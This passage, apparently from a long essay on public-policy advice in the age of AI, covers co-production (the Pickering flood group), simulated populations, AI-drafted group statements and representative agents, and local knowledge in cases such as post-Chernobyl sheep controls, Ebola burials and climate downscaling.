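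The falsehoods may not have caused the persuasion. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of good ones. Consistent with this, Hause Lin and colleagues found in experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, also published in 2025, that their models became much less persuasive when barred from using facts. In all three countries, models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, so two sides using the same tool may not get equally reliable arguments.

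Participants in these experiments talked to one model, and nobody argued against it. The effects could well be smaller in a council debate, where opponents can reply and people usually care more about their own street than about an issue a researcher has assigned them. The effects could also be larger, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and a property developer can now afford to have AI hold a long private conversation with every voter in a town before the meeting starts.

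Planning debates were already unequal because developers could hire lawyers and consultants, and AI may narrow that gap. In late 2025 *The Guardian* reported on Objector, a British service that used AI to write objections to planning applications for £45. Residents who couldn't afford a planning lawyer could produce a document that looked like the work of one. Critics feared that a flood of objections would bring the planning system to a halt, and a lawyer described AI-written objections that cited previous cases that didn't exist. If both sides use AI, officials may face more arguments than they can read and turn to AI to summarise them.

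A council can ask every speaker to name the assumption they reject, the value they would put in its place, and their evidence for the change. An eloquent 40-page objection that alters no assumption would then count for no more than a short one, while a one-line note from the café owners that the analysis left out the beach would add a row to the table. The council wouldn't have to judge who wrote an argument, which it can't do, or ban AI, which would mostly penalise people who admit to using it. Nobody seems to have tested whether this approach makes people harder to mislead, but it would at least give officials fewer claims to check, because they could begin with those that change the recommendation.

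## Co-production

The café owners in the coastal town had to ask the council to add the beach to its model because somebody had already built the model without it. Co-production, in which experts work with users and the people affected, would have given the owners a say in what the model covered before anyone ran it.

### Two meanings of the word

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology at Harvard, uses "co-production" to describe how science and social order shape each other. Societies build institutions around what they think they know, and those institutions influence what people find out next. In England, for example, the benefits of a flood scheme have to exceed its costs, as Landström, Whatmore and colleagues (2011) explain in *Coproducing flood risk knowledge*. Engineers therefore use standard models to estimate how likely floods of different sizes are and how much damage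 each would do. These models work well for a wall in a town but badly for many small changes to the hills upstream, which makes the wall easier to justify.

In 2005 Maria Carmen Lemos and Barbara Morehouse used "co-production" in a more practical sense. They studied a programme in the American Southwest in which climate scientists worked with water managers, ranchers and other users. They looked for co-operation between disciplines, continuing contact with users, and results that users could apply. Landström and colleagues follow a similar idea from the French sociologist Michel Callon. He distinguished teaching the public what scientists know, letting the public question scientists, and having the two investigate a problem together, and he used "co-production" only for the last.

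In Jasanoff's sense, all advice is co-produced, including a policy paper that an official gets from a language model in five minutes. Her idea can therefore help explain why advice looks the way it does, but it can't distinguish legitimate advice from illegitimate advice. Only co-production in the practical sense is something that a piece of advice can have or lack.

### Shaping the question

Luo and colleagues call participation "constitutive" when people help to set the terms of the work and "consultative" when they only give feedback. A council that shows residents a draft comparing a wall, staged protection and relocation is only consulting them. If residents had helped to choose the options, one of them might have proposed restoring the dunes, and the analysts would have had to find a way to model that.

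In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked lay people what anyone should do about harms that AI might cause in the media, then asked other lay people to rank the suggestions. After the researchers merged similar suggestions, 228 distinct measures remained. But the researchers had chosen the ten harms. They started with the top ten in a ranking based on earlier public ratings, and a policy expert on the team replaced three, including clickbait and changing job roles, with harms that seemed more open to policy. GPT-4 wrote the stories that introduced each harm. The team later dropped suggestions that no policy could carry out and replaced company names, such as Meta, with general categories.

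Each of these steps is defensible, and the participants contributed substantially. But a participant whose main concern was clickbait could only propose solutions to other problems. An official who reports that a department "involved the public" tells readers little without specifying the stage at which it did so.

### The flood group in Pickering

Pickering Beck has repeatedly flooded Pickering, a market town just below the moors in North Yorkshire. In 2001 the Environment Agency applied for permission to build flood walls in and near the town, but the walls proved too expensive, and residents disagreed strongly about whether they wanted them. The agency's consultants had also considered storing water upstream, but their model could represent only large reservoirs, and they had placed the storage on a tributary that contributed little to the floods.

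In June 2007, the month of another serious flood, a team of university researchers began advertising for residents to study flooding with them. According to the Ryedale Flood Research Group's *Making Space for People* (2008), eight local people joined and worked with the academics for a year. Everyone took part as an individual, and no one represented a council, a lobby or a category such as farmers. At the first meeting, the residents wanted to know whether the researchers had ties to the Environment Agency, which many people in the town distrusted. Research councils funded the work, and Landström and colleagues regard this independence as crucial to the residents' willingness to take part.

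At the second meeting, the members corrected the agency's flood maps from memory and marked measures they would like to try, ignoring cost and feasibility for the moment. The two ideas that stood out were holding water back in the hills with bunds, which are low earth embankments across a valley, and clearing plants and silt from the rivers.

The scientists had arrived with a model of their own, CRUM2D, for studying how land use affects the speed at which rain reaches a river. It couldn't represent small dams. They had also written a much simpler program to give the group a feel for the numbers, and they developed that into a new model, which covers the landscape with a grid of ground heights. To try out a bund, the user raises a line of cells across the valley. An opening at the bottom lets the stream through up to a fixed limit, and any extra water collects behind the bund. If $a$ is the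 area of a grid cell, $h$ the height of the water surface when the bund is full and $z_i$ the height of the ground in flooded cell $i$, the bund can store

$$V = a\sum_i (h - z_i).$$

At the third meeting, the members used laptops to simulate bunds of different heights and saw how much less water reached the town. They also criticised the results and asked what would happen if a bund failed, whether delaying one stream would make its flood peak coincide with another's, and how farmers would get compensation. Most concluded that upstream storage could reduce flooding fairly cheaply. After this meeting, the modellers stopped using CRUM2D because they couldn't adapt it in time to the questions the group cared about.

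For the rivers, the group used HEC-RAS, a standard American model, because it already suited the question. They used members' photographs and a resident's video to help estimate how much the plants slowed the water. They found that plants and silt could add significantly to local floods, and recommended that the authorities assess any decision to stop clearing a river as carefully as they would a new flood scheme.

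About 200 people came to the Ryedale Flood Research Group's exhibition in October 2008, where they could try the bund model, though nobody had yet validated it in the conventional way. By then the group had briefed the Environment Agency, and the government was looking for projects to reduce floods by changing how people manage land. It chose Pickering in 2009. The group's *News & Events* quotes an agency manager who called its work "very much a catalyst" for the bid and said that its model had saved the later project significant costs.

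### What the engineers built

The group had recommended a few small bunds. The Environment Agency planned two larger ones, to hold about 85,000 cubic metres of water at a cost of £1.15 million. It had secured the money when new modelling showed that a failure would endanger the public. According to Forest Research's *Report on the Development of the Large Flood Storage Bund* (2015), reservoir safety rules then required the bunds to withstand a flood expected once in 10,000 years, which raised the cost to £3.2 million. In 2011 the agency went back to the group's idea of many small bunds, but it couldn't find enough suitable sites, partly because of protected habitats. Engineers then warned that a series of small bunds would probably count as linked reservoirs under proposed rules, and so need expensive safety work too.

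In the end the agency built a single large bund, which holds up to 120,000 cubic metres. Walker (2015), in *Slowing the Flow*, gives its completion date as September 2015. Construction cost about £2 million, and the total, including design and agreements with landowners, was about £3.2 million. If a flood brings 10 cubic metres a second more than the opening lets through, the bund takes

$$\frac{120{,}000}{10} = 12{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

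to fill, or three hours and twenty minutes. A longer flood of that size would overtop it.

The partners also placed 167 leaky dams of wood and 187 of heather bales in streams and drains, and planted 44 hectares of woodland. Nisbet, Roe and colleagues (2015), in *Slowing the Flow at Pickering*, estimate that the whole scheme cuts the chance of a flood in the town from 25% a year to 4% or less. Over ten years, the chance of at least one flood falls from

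$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 94\% \quad \text{to} \quad 1 - 0.96^{10} \approx 34\%.$$

The first real test came on Boxing Day 2015. Forest Research's *Slowing the Flow at Pickering* reports that the measures lowered the flood peak by 15–20% and kept water out of a few homes and the museum. About half the reduction came from the bund and half from work on the land upstream. This is the project's own assessment, and some people objected that less rain had fallen there than in places that flooded badly.

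So the authorities adopted the residents' main idea, but in a form the residents hadn't proposed. The residents had been right to ask about bund failure, but their model couldn't show what the safety rules would cost. The authorities also took up only part of the advice. Upstream storage fitted a national policy of working with natural processes. Clearing the rivers would have gone against the policy of doing less clearing, and Nisbet and colleagues list no river clearing among the completed measures.

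### Conditions for simulated populations

Some AI advice comes from simulating the people whom a group like Pickering's would have invited. In April 2026 Luo and colleagues proposed three preconditions for letting such simulations inform important decisions. They argue from principle and from earlier research on discrimination by technology. They don't report any government that has met all three, so hypothetical cases are needed to show how the preconditions would work.

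The first recommendation from Luo and colleagues is "Do not treat simulations of marginalized populations as neutral technical outputs." Suppose a city simulates how immigrant families would use a new clinic, using a model trained on the records of an old clinic that few of them visited. If they stayed away because the staff asked for residence papers, the simulation will mistake the effect of that policy for low demand. More records of the same kind won't help. Luo and colleagues want developers to check such a model against what the families report, collect data for it with them, and state which differences within the group it misses. Where this is impossible, developers should leave the group out and say so prominently. Leaving immigrants out of the model in this way is honest, but the clinic may then be too small for them.

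A more accurate simulation can also be more dangerous. Luo and colleagues point out that a model built to improve services for immigrants could help a hostile government plan deportations. Meeting the first precondition would make the model more useful for both purposes.

The second is not to simulate people without their participation. The people being simulated should help choose the scenarios and outcomes, check the model against their experience, and have a formal chance to contest its interpretation before it informs a recommendation. Focus group participants contributed to the personas in Singapore's Echo app, but speaking in a focus group is different from deciding what officials will later ask a persona. Finance ministries usually keep Budget announcements secret beforehand, so business owners could hardly have helped design a live test, but they could have judged whether the personas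 reacted to last year's Budget as they themselves had.

A simulation can diverge from a community's own account and still be correct, so Luo and colleagues go too far in treating any such divergence as a failure of the model. For example, residents might sincerely say that they would leave home at the first flood warning, while a simulation correctly predicts that they will stay to move the furniture upstairs.

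The third precondition is accountability. It requires a record of who made each important choice, validation that the party commissioning the simulation doesn't control, and a way for the people affected to challenge the simulation. For example, a concert organiser might pay for a simulation in which everyone leaves the arena within eight minutes, and sell more tickets as a result. If the developer left out people who use wheelchairs, the record would show whose decision that was, and a disability group could object before the concert. An independent validator would be less likely than the organiser to overlook the omission. But the validator would still have to rely on drills and measured walking speeds, because it can't stage the evacuation of a frightened crowd.

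### From residents' words to a planning model

In Pickering, the modellers had about two months between meetings to turn an idea about small dams into a working program. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could do such work from a description in ordinary words. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 Instant to identify the parts of a model, then work out how different parties see the problem, then combine these views, and finally write the program. They checked the result at each stage and asked for corrections.

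One of their two test problems is a standard exercise about a town that earns money by polluting a lake. The pollution in the lake, $X_t$ in year $t$, changes over the year by

$$X_{t+1} - X_t = a_t + n_t + R(X_t) - bX_t, \quad \text{where} \quad R(X) = \frac{X^q}{1+X^q}.$$

Here $a_t$ is what the town adds and $n_t$ what flows in naturally. The lake removes a share $b$ of its pollution each year, but it also recycles an amount $R$, and $q$ controls how sharply this recycling rises. Above a critical level, recycling outpaces removal and the lake can't recover by itself. With $q = 2$, the two are equal when

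$$\frac{X}{1+X^2} = b,$$

which gives a critical level of about 0.54 if $b$ is 0.42, and 0.33 if $b$ is 0.3.

In the run that Pei and colleagues describe in detail, ChatGPT's first answer treated the critical level as a constant. The mistake looks minor, but a town that used 0.54 for a lake whose true limit was 0.33 could ruin it while believing that it had room to spare. The second problem was an electricity market, which the researchers described once in full and once briefly. These are the average numbers of corrections over four runs:

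| Stage | Lake | Market, full description | Market, brief description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the parts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Add the parties' views | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Combine the views | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write the program | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

ChatGPT 5.2 is no longer among the strongest models, and a current one would probably make fewer programming errors. A better model would be less likely to remove the need for the 4.5 corrections to the brief description, because most of them supplied facts that the description had left out, such as the penalty for delivering too little power. The researchers could supply these facts because they had written the full version.

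Nobody with a stake in the lake or power-market problems took part in the study. The researchers named two parties for each problem, such as the local community and the environmental regulator, and ChatGPT generated each party's likely goals and possible actions. The researchers counted an answer as correct when it matched their own description. In Pickering, the scientists had no such description to match, and the residents' ideas led them to abandon the model they had brought. In an earlier conference abstract, *LLM-assisted initial problem conceptualization in decision-making under deep uncertainty*, Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2025) wanted stakeholders to run the process themselves, but the 2026 version mostly puts researchers in charge.

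The method could still help a real group. If an AI model can program a new kind of dam during the coffee break, residents can try an idea, see it fail and propose another on the same evening. Pei and colleagues also suggest that planners who can't involve everyone use language models to find viewpoints they have overlooked. The safest way to use such a list is to decide whom to invite. If the model suggests that anglers care about the lake, the town can ask some anglers.

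### Statements drafted by AI

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people should settle public questions by exchanging reasons. In their experiments, small groups in the United Kingdom considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Each member wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose one. The members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators in about 56% of comparisons, and their views tended to move closer together.

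The members took part by writing the opinions and criticisms, but the researchers set the questions, and the members never had to talk to one another. *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (Shen, Cabrera and colleagues, 2020) had already argued that adding up individual preferences misses much of the value of deliberation, in which people learn why others disagree and hear from those who have most to lose. It also questioned whether consensus should always be the goal. In 2024, other researchers responded to that concern with generative social choice, which produces a set of statements representing different parts of a group in proportion to their size, instead of one statement for everybody.

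Agreement on a text can also be too easy. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents, speaking for simulated people, worked out rules for large groups of AI agents while another AI drafted the text. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. When the agents had to divide a fixed budget instead, outcomes varied more and there was more to be unhappy about. Real people may well argue over wording more than these agents did, but everyone in the coastal town could probably sign a statement that the council should "protect residents at a reasonable cost while respecting the community", and the council would be no closer to choosing between the wall and relocation.

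### Agents that speak for people

In their main study, Anthis and colleagues replaced the simulated people with 746 real ones, recruited online in the United States. Each participant tried three ways of dividing a budget between four priorities for AI safety, in random order and on different topics. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in the same kind of discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone.

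On a scale from 1 to 10, participants gave their own discussion 7.6 for satisfaction, the discussion by agents 6.9 and the single model 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction that people lost when a single model replaced their own participation. That figure comes from a separate questionnaire. On the 10-point scale the share is

$$\frac{6.9 - 6.1}{7.6 - 6.1} \approx 53\%.$$

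The figure for fairness was 82%, and the remaining gap between speaking for oneself and having an agent speak could be due to chance. Most participants felt that their agents had represented them accurately, though one complained that theirs had been "steamrolled".

People who had an agent gave an interview, and the agent then represented them. They couldn't answer a new argument or change their minds halfway through, and their own preferred budgets shifted slightly less than when they spoke for themselves (13.9 percentage points against 15.4). Even in the direct discussion, each participant was the only human present, so the study can't show how agents compare with a meeting of neighbours. When participants were asked to imagine a discussion with other people, half preferred that and half preferred agents.

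The researchers also tested what gives an agent influence, in 5,947 discussions on behalf of simulated people. If a person wants to give priority $i$ a share $p_i$ of the budget, in percent, and the group settles on $g_i$, the two budgets have a similarity of

$$100 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - g_i|.$$

Someone who wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and gets four equal shares of 25 scores 80. Agents got results closer to their person's wishes when that person had told them to write at length, co-operate less or state demands in numbers. Agents also did better when they spoke later, and those based on Claude Opus 5 gained more than those based on four rival models. None of these advantages has anything to do with how many people hold a view or how strongly a decision affects them.

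Anthis and colleagues see agents as most useful where people can't take part directly, for example because the discussion depends on confidential information. But people would also be least able to check their agents in these cases. If an agent concedes after reading a confidential file, the person it represents can't know whether the file would have persuaded them too.

### Cost, capture and independence

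Co-production takes time that some decisions don't allow. The Pickering group met for a year, but a government facing an epidemic may have to decide within a week. The group estimated that its research cost less than £110,000 and compared this with the £750,000 that the local press reported for earlier studies of flood options. That comparison overstates the saving, because the earlier studies had other tasks and the group's proposal still needed years of design. However, most of the delay before 2015 came from safety rules, funding, landowners and wet ground, which would have delayed an expert's plan as well. Co-production is easiest to justify for decisions that are slow and hard to reverse. For faster ones, a health department could bring residents together before the next epidemic to discuss which harms its models should include.

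A more serious worry is that organised interests will fill the seats. A trade association can send someone to every meeting, while a parent with two jobs can't. Attendance may also fall as the work becomes more technical. Landström and colleagues describe a river-planning project in Portugal that had 57 representatives of interested parties at its first workshop, 17 at the second and 20 at the third. The group in Pickering recruited individuals instead of delegates, but those eight people had chosen themselves, and nobody had asked the rest of the town whether they should speak for it. Choosing members by lottery and paying them would help. AI agents would let the busy parent be represented, but an association could also use them to lobby in a new way, by sending its members instructions that make their agents long-winded and stubborn.

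Scientists may also fear for their independence. The Pickering modellers let residents decide what to study, and when they presented the work at a conference, some colleagues objected to using knowledge that didn't come from physics. The objection is strong if residents can also decide the answer. They couldn't in Pickering, where the engineers who later checked the proposal had no obligation to the group and rejected the small bunds. The residents themselves had insisted on scientists who didn't depend on the agency whose plans were in dispute. An expert who works only for that agency isn't obviously more independent than one who takes questions from residents.

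### Does it improve decisions?

There is little evidence that co-production leads to better outcomes. Most accounts of Pickering come from people who worked on it, and there is no similar town without a group to compare it with. An official review of the 2007 floods had already called for working with natural processes, so the Environment Agency might have turned to upstream storage even without the group. Researchers are also more likely to write about groups that changed something than about groups that achieved nothing.

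A defender of co-production can reply that people are entitled to help frame a decision that will change their lives, whether or not their help improves it. This is a good argument from fairness, but it doesn't support the Pickering group's further claim that co-produced knowledge is more useful or cheaper.

Governments could test that claim by choosing at random which flood-prone towns get a group and which get ordinary consultation. If half the towns with consultation adopted a flood plan within five years, and 70% of those with a group did, researchers would need about 90 towns of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At £110,000 each, the groups would cost about £10 million, roughly three times the price of Pickering's bund. Comparing flood damage would take decades, but within five years researchers could learn whether councils had acted on the advice and whether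 residents outside the groups thought it fair.

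## Locality

Locality has three parts, which are how well advice fits the place, local knowledge and the local public. Advice can fit one of these without fitting the other two. The flood group in Pickering combined all three.

Advice is accurate for a place if its claims hold there. An engineer could forecast the coastal town's tides from a harbour gauge without visiting the town or speaking to a resident. Advice uses local knowledge if it draws on what people have learned by living or working in the place. A report could quote a dozen fishermen on where the waves break and still be wrong about the sea in fifty years. Advice is locally answerable if local people can make those who give or use it explain, change or drop it. An elected council answers to its town even if it copies its flood plan from a town on a different kind of coast.

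### Three weeks in Cumbria

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of northern and western Britain. The government first dismissed the effects as negligible, but on 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in Cumbria and other upland areas. It told farmers the ban would last about three weeks. The Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports* puts the total under restriction at around 9,800 farm holdings and more than four million sheep. The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012, almost 26 years later.

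The forecast had some science behind it. As Anne Nisbet (2026) explains in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, lambs excrete caesium so fast that the concentration in their meat halves about every 12 days. In May, officials had found 1,500 becquerels (a measure of radioactivity) per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, against a limit of 1,000. If the lambs took in no more caesium, three weeks would reduce that to

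$$1{,}500 \times 0.5^{21/12} \approx 450.$$

But the lambs did take in more caesium. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, a study based on interviews with the farmers, Wynne traces the mistake to research on lowland clay, which binds caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The hills have acid peat, where caesium stays mobile and keeps returning to the grass and then to the sheep. The scientists took up to two years to recognise this.

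The 26 years reflect more than the scientists' error. The peat explains why the caesium persisted, but the choice of how to measure risk also affected how long the restrictions lasted. By August 1990 the number of restricted farms in England and Wales had already fallen by about 90%. For the rest, officials kept the limit of 1,000 becquerels without questioning it. When the Food Standards Agency calculated the dose to people who ate a lot of this lamb, it got at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, far below the usual reference level of 1 millisievert. BBC News' *Post-Chernobyl disaster sheep controls lifted on last UK farms* reported that lifting the controls freed the last eight farms in Cumbria and 327 in Wales.

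### What the farmers knew

Hill farmers have to sell their lambs before the valley grass runs out in autumn. In the summer of 1986, scientists advised them to wait, saying contamination would soon fall. Farmers who waited found that it hadn't fallen, and they lost their compensation because they had missed the deadline for selling.

The scientists also tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would keep it out of the grass. They spread different amounts on plots of hillside and fenced sheep into each plot. The farmers warned that these sheep were used to roaming open fells and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. According to Wynne, the scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given.

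Listening to the farmers would have saved the trial, but it might not have corrected the three-week forecast. The farmers knew the ground was peat, but chemists had to find out how caesium behaves in it. The farmers were also unsure where the caesium had come from. Many suspected Sellafield, the nuclear plant on the coast below, where a reactor fire in 1957 had contaminated much the same area. Nobody had measured radioactivity in the nearby uplands before 1986, so officials had no earlier readings to reassure them with.

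In a written answer in Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament, the government itself rejected a landowners' claim about soil erosion because the claim relied on a study of silty soil in the United States.

Relations improved most with scientists from a nearby research institute, who lived in the area and admitted what they didn't know. Farmers helped take the measurements and discussed the results. In 1997 Nisbet's own organisation, a public radiation protection body, asked farmers and other groups about alternatives to the restrictions, such as clean feed or capsules that stop sheep absorbing caesium. The participants rejected many of these, partly because treated lamb might lose its natural image. Monitoring reassured customers, so many farmers preferred to keep it. Having more say therefore didn't end the restrictions sooner, nor did it restore the farmers' trust in central government.

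### Burying the dead safely

The body of someone who has died of Ebola is highly infectious. In Sierra Leone, families traditionally wash and dress their dead, and *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* links 80% of new infections there in November 2014 to traditional burials. The advice not to touch the dead was accurate for Sierra Leone. But early burial teams loaded unmarked body bags onto a truck, used unmarked graves and kept relatives from watching. *Improving Burial Practices and Cemetery Management During an Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* warns that this discouraged families from reporting deaths and so may have helped the virus spread.

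In Monrovia, the capital of neighbouring Liberia, heavy rain on swampy ground brought recently buried bodies back to the surface in August 2014. The president ordered cremation, which made sense given the disease and the wet ground but broke a taboo. People accepted it reluctantly and incompletely, according to *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015*. Liberians interviewed for *Social Consequences of Ebola Containment Measures in Liberia* agreed that cremation had been necessary at the height of the epidemic, but objected to how the authorities carried it out and to its continuing after deaths had fallen. The government lifted the order in late December, when a cemetery opened outside the capital.

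Sierra Leone changed its burial practices with the help of religious leaders. Lyons, Winters and colleagues (2021), in *Engaging religious leaders to promote safe burial practices*, describe how burial teams learned to perform a ritual cleansing without water, wrap the body in a shroud, let the family watch and have a religious leader say the final prayer. Relatives were still not allowed to touch the body. Between October and December 2014, more than 6,000 religious leaders were trained to explain the new practice.

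Jalloh, Sengeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence of behaviour change during an Ebola virus disease outbreak, Sierra Leone*, surveyed households during the epidemic and asked about burials three times:

| Share of respondents who | October 2014 | December 2014 | July 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| would accept a funeral without touching or washing the body | 64% | 86% | 80% |
| would wait for the burial team | 86% | 96% | 96% |
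| said, unprompted, that they avoided burials involving contact | 27% | 47% | 49% |

The largest changes came while religious leaders were spreading the new message, but the epidemic also peaked in November and many other measures began at about the same time. Willingness to wait for a burial team rose more in the regions with the most cases, so seeing neighbours die may have changed minds too.

Lyons and colleagues analyzed the December survey further and found that 89% of people who had recently heard an imam or pastor warn against touching the dead would accept a safe alternative to a traditional burial, compared with 77% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for region, age, sex, education and religion. In both groups, however, 95% said they would avoid touching the body, so the sermons may have made the alternative acceptable more than they taught people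 about the danger. People who hear sermons may also differ in other ways from people who don't, and most of the answers record what respondents said they would do rather than what they did.

The effect on the epidemic is even less certain. *Estimating the number of secondary Ebola cases resulting from an unsafe burial* calculates that the Red Cross's safe burials in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone prevented between 1,411 and 10,452 cases, making the epidemic between 5% and 37% smaller. That range covers the whole burial programme, so it can't show how many families would have refused the teams if the rites had not changed.

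The new rites gave villages only limited control over burials. For *Rural populations exposed to Ebola Virus Disease respond positively*, Mokuwa and Maat (2020) held discussions in 14 villages in Sierra Leone. They report that communities offered to run safe burials themselves, but the authorities ignored or rejected the offers. The official burials used local knowledge of what a decent funeral requires, but outsiders still made most of the decisions.

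A later epidemic in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo gives some reason to think this was a mistake. *Performance of a safe and dignified burial intervention during an Ebola epidemic* (Warsame, Eamer and colleagues, 2023) examined 14,624 requests for burials in 2018 and 2019. Teams completed 61% of burials successfully, against a target of 80%. Burials by local government teams, or by villagers whom the Red Cross had trained and equipped, were less likely to fail than those by the Red Cross's own mobile teams. The teams were not assigned at random, so some may have had easier burials to do.

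Official figures can also leave out what local people know. In February 2015, evidence of a "secret burial" near Freetown led to a community meeting. A man had put his dead daughter's body down a latrine, but among people working on the epidemic, the term suggested the rituals of secret societies. *Engaging 'communities'* notes that the daily national briefings usually omitted such details. An AI model that summarised the briefings could not have recovered them.

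### From global scenarios to one valley

A global climate scenario combines a path for greenhouse gas emissions with assumptions about population, economic growth and policy. A council can't use it to predict when rain will fall in a particular valley or how farmers there will respond. *Advancing Relevance, Credibility, Legitimacy, and Effectiveness as a Heuristic for Local-Parallel Scenarios* describes three ways to produce local scenarios. Experts can refine the global data for a region. Residents can build their own scenarios from their memories and knowledge of the place and their hopes for it. Or planners can take the outer limits from the global scenario and let residents fill in the rest.

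In a dairy valley, for example, the global scenario might provide the amount of warming and the world price of milk. Farmers would add which fields flood first and how many bad years would make them stop keeping cows. Scenarios made only by experts can look like instructions from outsiders, and the article reports that some rural New Zealanders saw researchers as "suits from the city". Residents working alone may overlook important research or changes elsewhere. Combining expert and local knowledge helps, but researchers have no agreed method for scaling down the global social and economic assumptions, so two competent teams could produce different scenarios for the same valley.

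New Zealand's founding treaty of 1840 partly determines who counts as the local public. Under the Māori version, Te Tiriti o Waitangi, Māori keep governance rights and responsibilities over their ancestral land. Many iwi (tribes) own farms and forests, and many live near exposed coasts. The article therefore says that any local consultation must include an iwi or a hapū (a smaller kinship group) as an equal partner from the start. Ideally, Māori would design the scenarios themselves, with mostly Māori researchers and according to Māori values, though a shortage of technical capacity can prevent this. Only the iwi can agree to a plan to move its coastal settlement, even if an AI model might predict how the iwi would respond.

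Scaling down also has technical limits. Winsberg (2026) argues in *The Perverse Incentives of Climate Integration* that people are using global climate models beyond their validated scope. The models are good at projecting long-term trends for the globe or a continent, but much less reliable for a small region over the next 10 or 20 years, especially for rainfall. Yet research funders increasingly want climate projections in studies of health, farming and fisheries. A researcher who has to forecast illness from wildfire smoke over the next 12 years may find no sound projection of the smoke and use a poor one. The resulting study can make an increase in smoke look inevitable, even though deliberately burning undergrowth might reduce it.

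Several of the funding calls that Winsberg quotes invite research on climate change without demanding a projection, so the pressure may be weaker than the article suggests. The warning about scale still holds. Winsberg describes climate models as typically more precise than accurate, and AI-generated advice can make this worse because a language model can turn a projection for a square a hundred kilometres wide into a fluent paragraph about a single street.

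SERVIR, a programme run by the US space and aid agencies from 2005 to 2025, took more care with the last step. Before choosing any satellite data, its regional centres asked government agencies which decisions they had to make. In Kenya, maps of seasonal water went into the drought authority's existing monthly bulletins, so herders and officials didn't need a separate product. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* reports that some services kept running after American funding ended. NASA staff helped write that review, and it is too soon to know how long the services will last.

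### Geographic and language bias in AI models

AI models learn from text, and people have written much more about some places than others. WorldBench (Moayeri et al., 2024) tests how well language models recall national statistics from the World Bank. Across 20 models, average error rates were about 1.5 times as high for countries in sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America.

The same year, Rohin Manvi and colleagues at Stanford asked models to rate places all over the world. On some measurable subjects, the ratings closely matched the real figures. On qualities such as residents' intelligence or morality, the models tended to give lower ratings to poorer places, including most of Africa. An official would probably never ask for such ratings, but the same prejudice could affect advice on which district can be trusted to run its own flood defences.

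A model's accuracy can also depend on the language of the question. OpenAI had translators put a standard multiple-choice exam into 14 languages. GPT-4o answered about 89% of the questions correctly in English and 62% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, mainly in Nigeria. o1, a model from later in 2024, scored 92% and 75%, so the gap shrank from 27 percentage points to 17. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that about 85% of the exam's questions requiring geographical knowledge concern North America or Europe. A high score in Yoruba would therefore be weak evidence that a model can advise a Nigerian town well.

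All these models are now obsolete, and current ones probably do better. But accuracy on national statistics and exam questions doesn't show that a model knows the conditions on a particular hillside. A model could give the correct average rainfall for Britain and still apply lowland soil research to the fells. In 1986 the published research on caesium in soil dealt mainly with clay, so a language model trained on it would probably have repeated the three-week forecast, even when writing in English about a place in England.

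Few evaluations come close to testing local advice. A review by Mehryar and colleagues found that AI tools for adapting to climate change concentrate on hazards, such as the depth of a flood, and on who or what is exposed to them. They do much less to assess how well people could cope or to help a community decide what to protect first.

*Building trustworthy AI tools for climate scientists* describes a workshop for a tool that Nesta, a British innovation foundation, was developing with the Met Office, the national weather service. Climate experts rated answers to a question about the best data for judging flood and heat risk in London by the 2050s. Some answers were labelled as coming from AI, some as coming from human experts, and some had no label. The experts put less trust in AI answers that didn't identify their sources. They most often based their ratings on detail, relevance and the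 reputation of the source, and less often on accuracy. The exercise measured what experts trusted, but testing locality would also require checking the answers against London's drains and streets and finding out whether Londoners could get the advice changed.

### When local people are not the only ones affected

A community may accept advice that protects its own interests while harming other people. The coastal town's wall, for example, might deprive the next village's beach of sand. The advice to build it could then be unfair to the village even if every resident of the town approved.

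Something similar happened on a national grassland in Wyoming, where ranchers graze cattle among prairie dogs. The state classes these burrowing rodents as pests because they eat the grass, while the US Forest Service lists them as a species of special concern. In 2018 a working group of ranchers, officials, scientists and nonprofit organisations began advising the Forest Service on a new plan. *Contesting and Integrating Multiple Ways of Knowing in Collaborative Natural Resource Governance* (Levy, Hillis and colleagues, 2026) reports that conservation groups from outside the working group challenged the plan in court. In 2024 an appeals court sent it back to the Forest Service to correct deficiencies in its analysis. Agreement within the working group hadn't settled the matter for everyone with an interest in federal land, though the ruling doesn't show that ranchers had captured the group.

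Local objections can rest on accurate observation as well as self-interest. One study found that prairie dog colonies can make the remaining grass more nutritious, a finding one rancher dismissed as "hogwash". A federal researcher explained that the measurements came from small colonies at the edge of the area, while many landowners faced large colonies with no grass left. Both descriptions were accurate, but the study didn't answer the ranchers' question.

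"Local acceptance" can also mean acceptance by a few powerful people. According to the New Zealand article, wealthy landowners with family connections and seats on local bodies can dominate a discussion while other residents say little. A council that considers only the views expressed may mistake the other residents' silence for consent.

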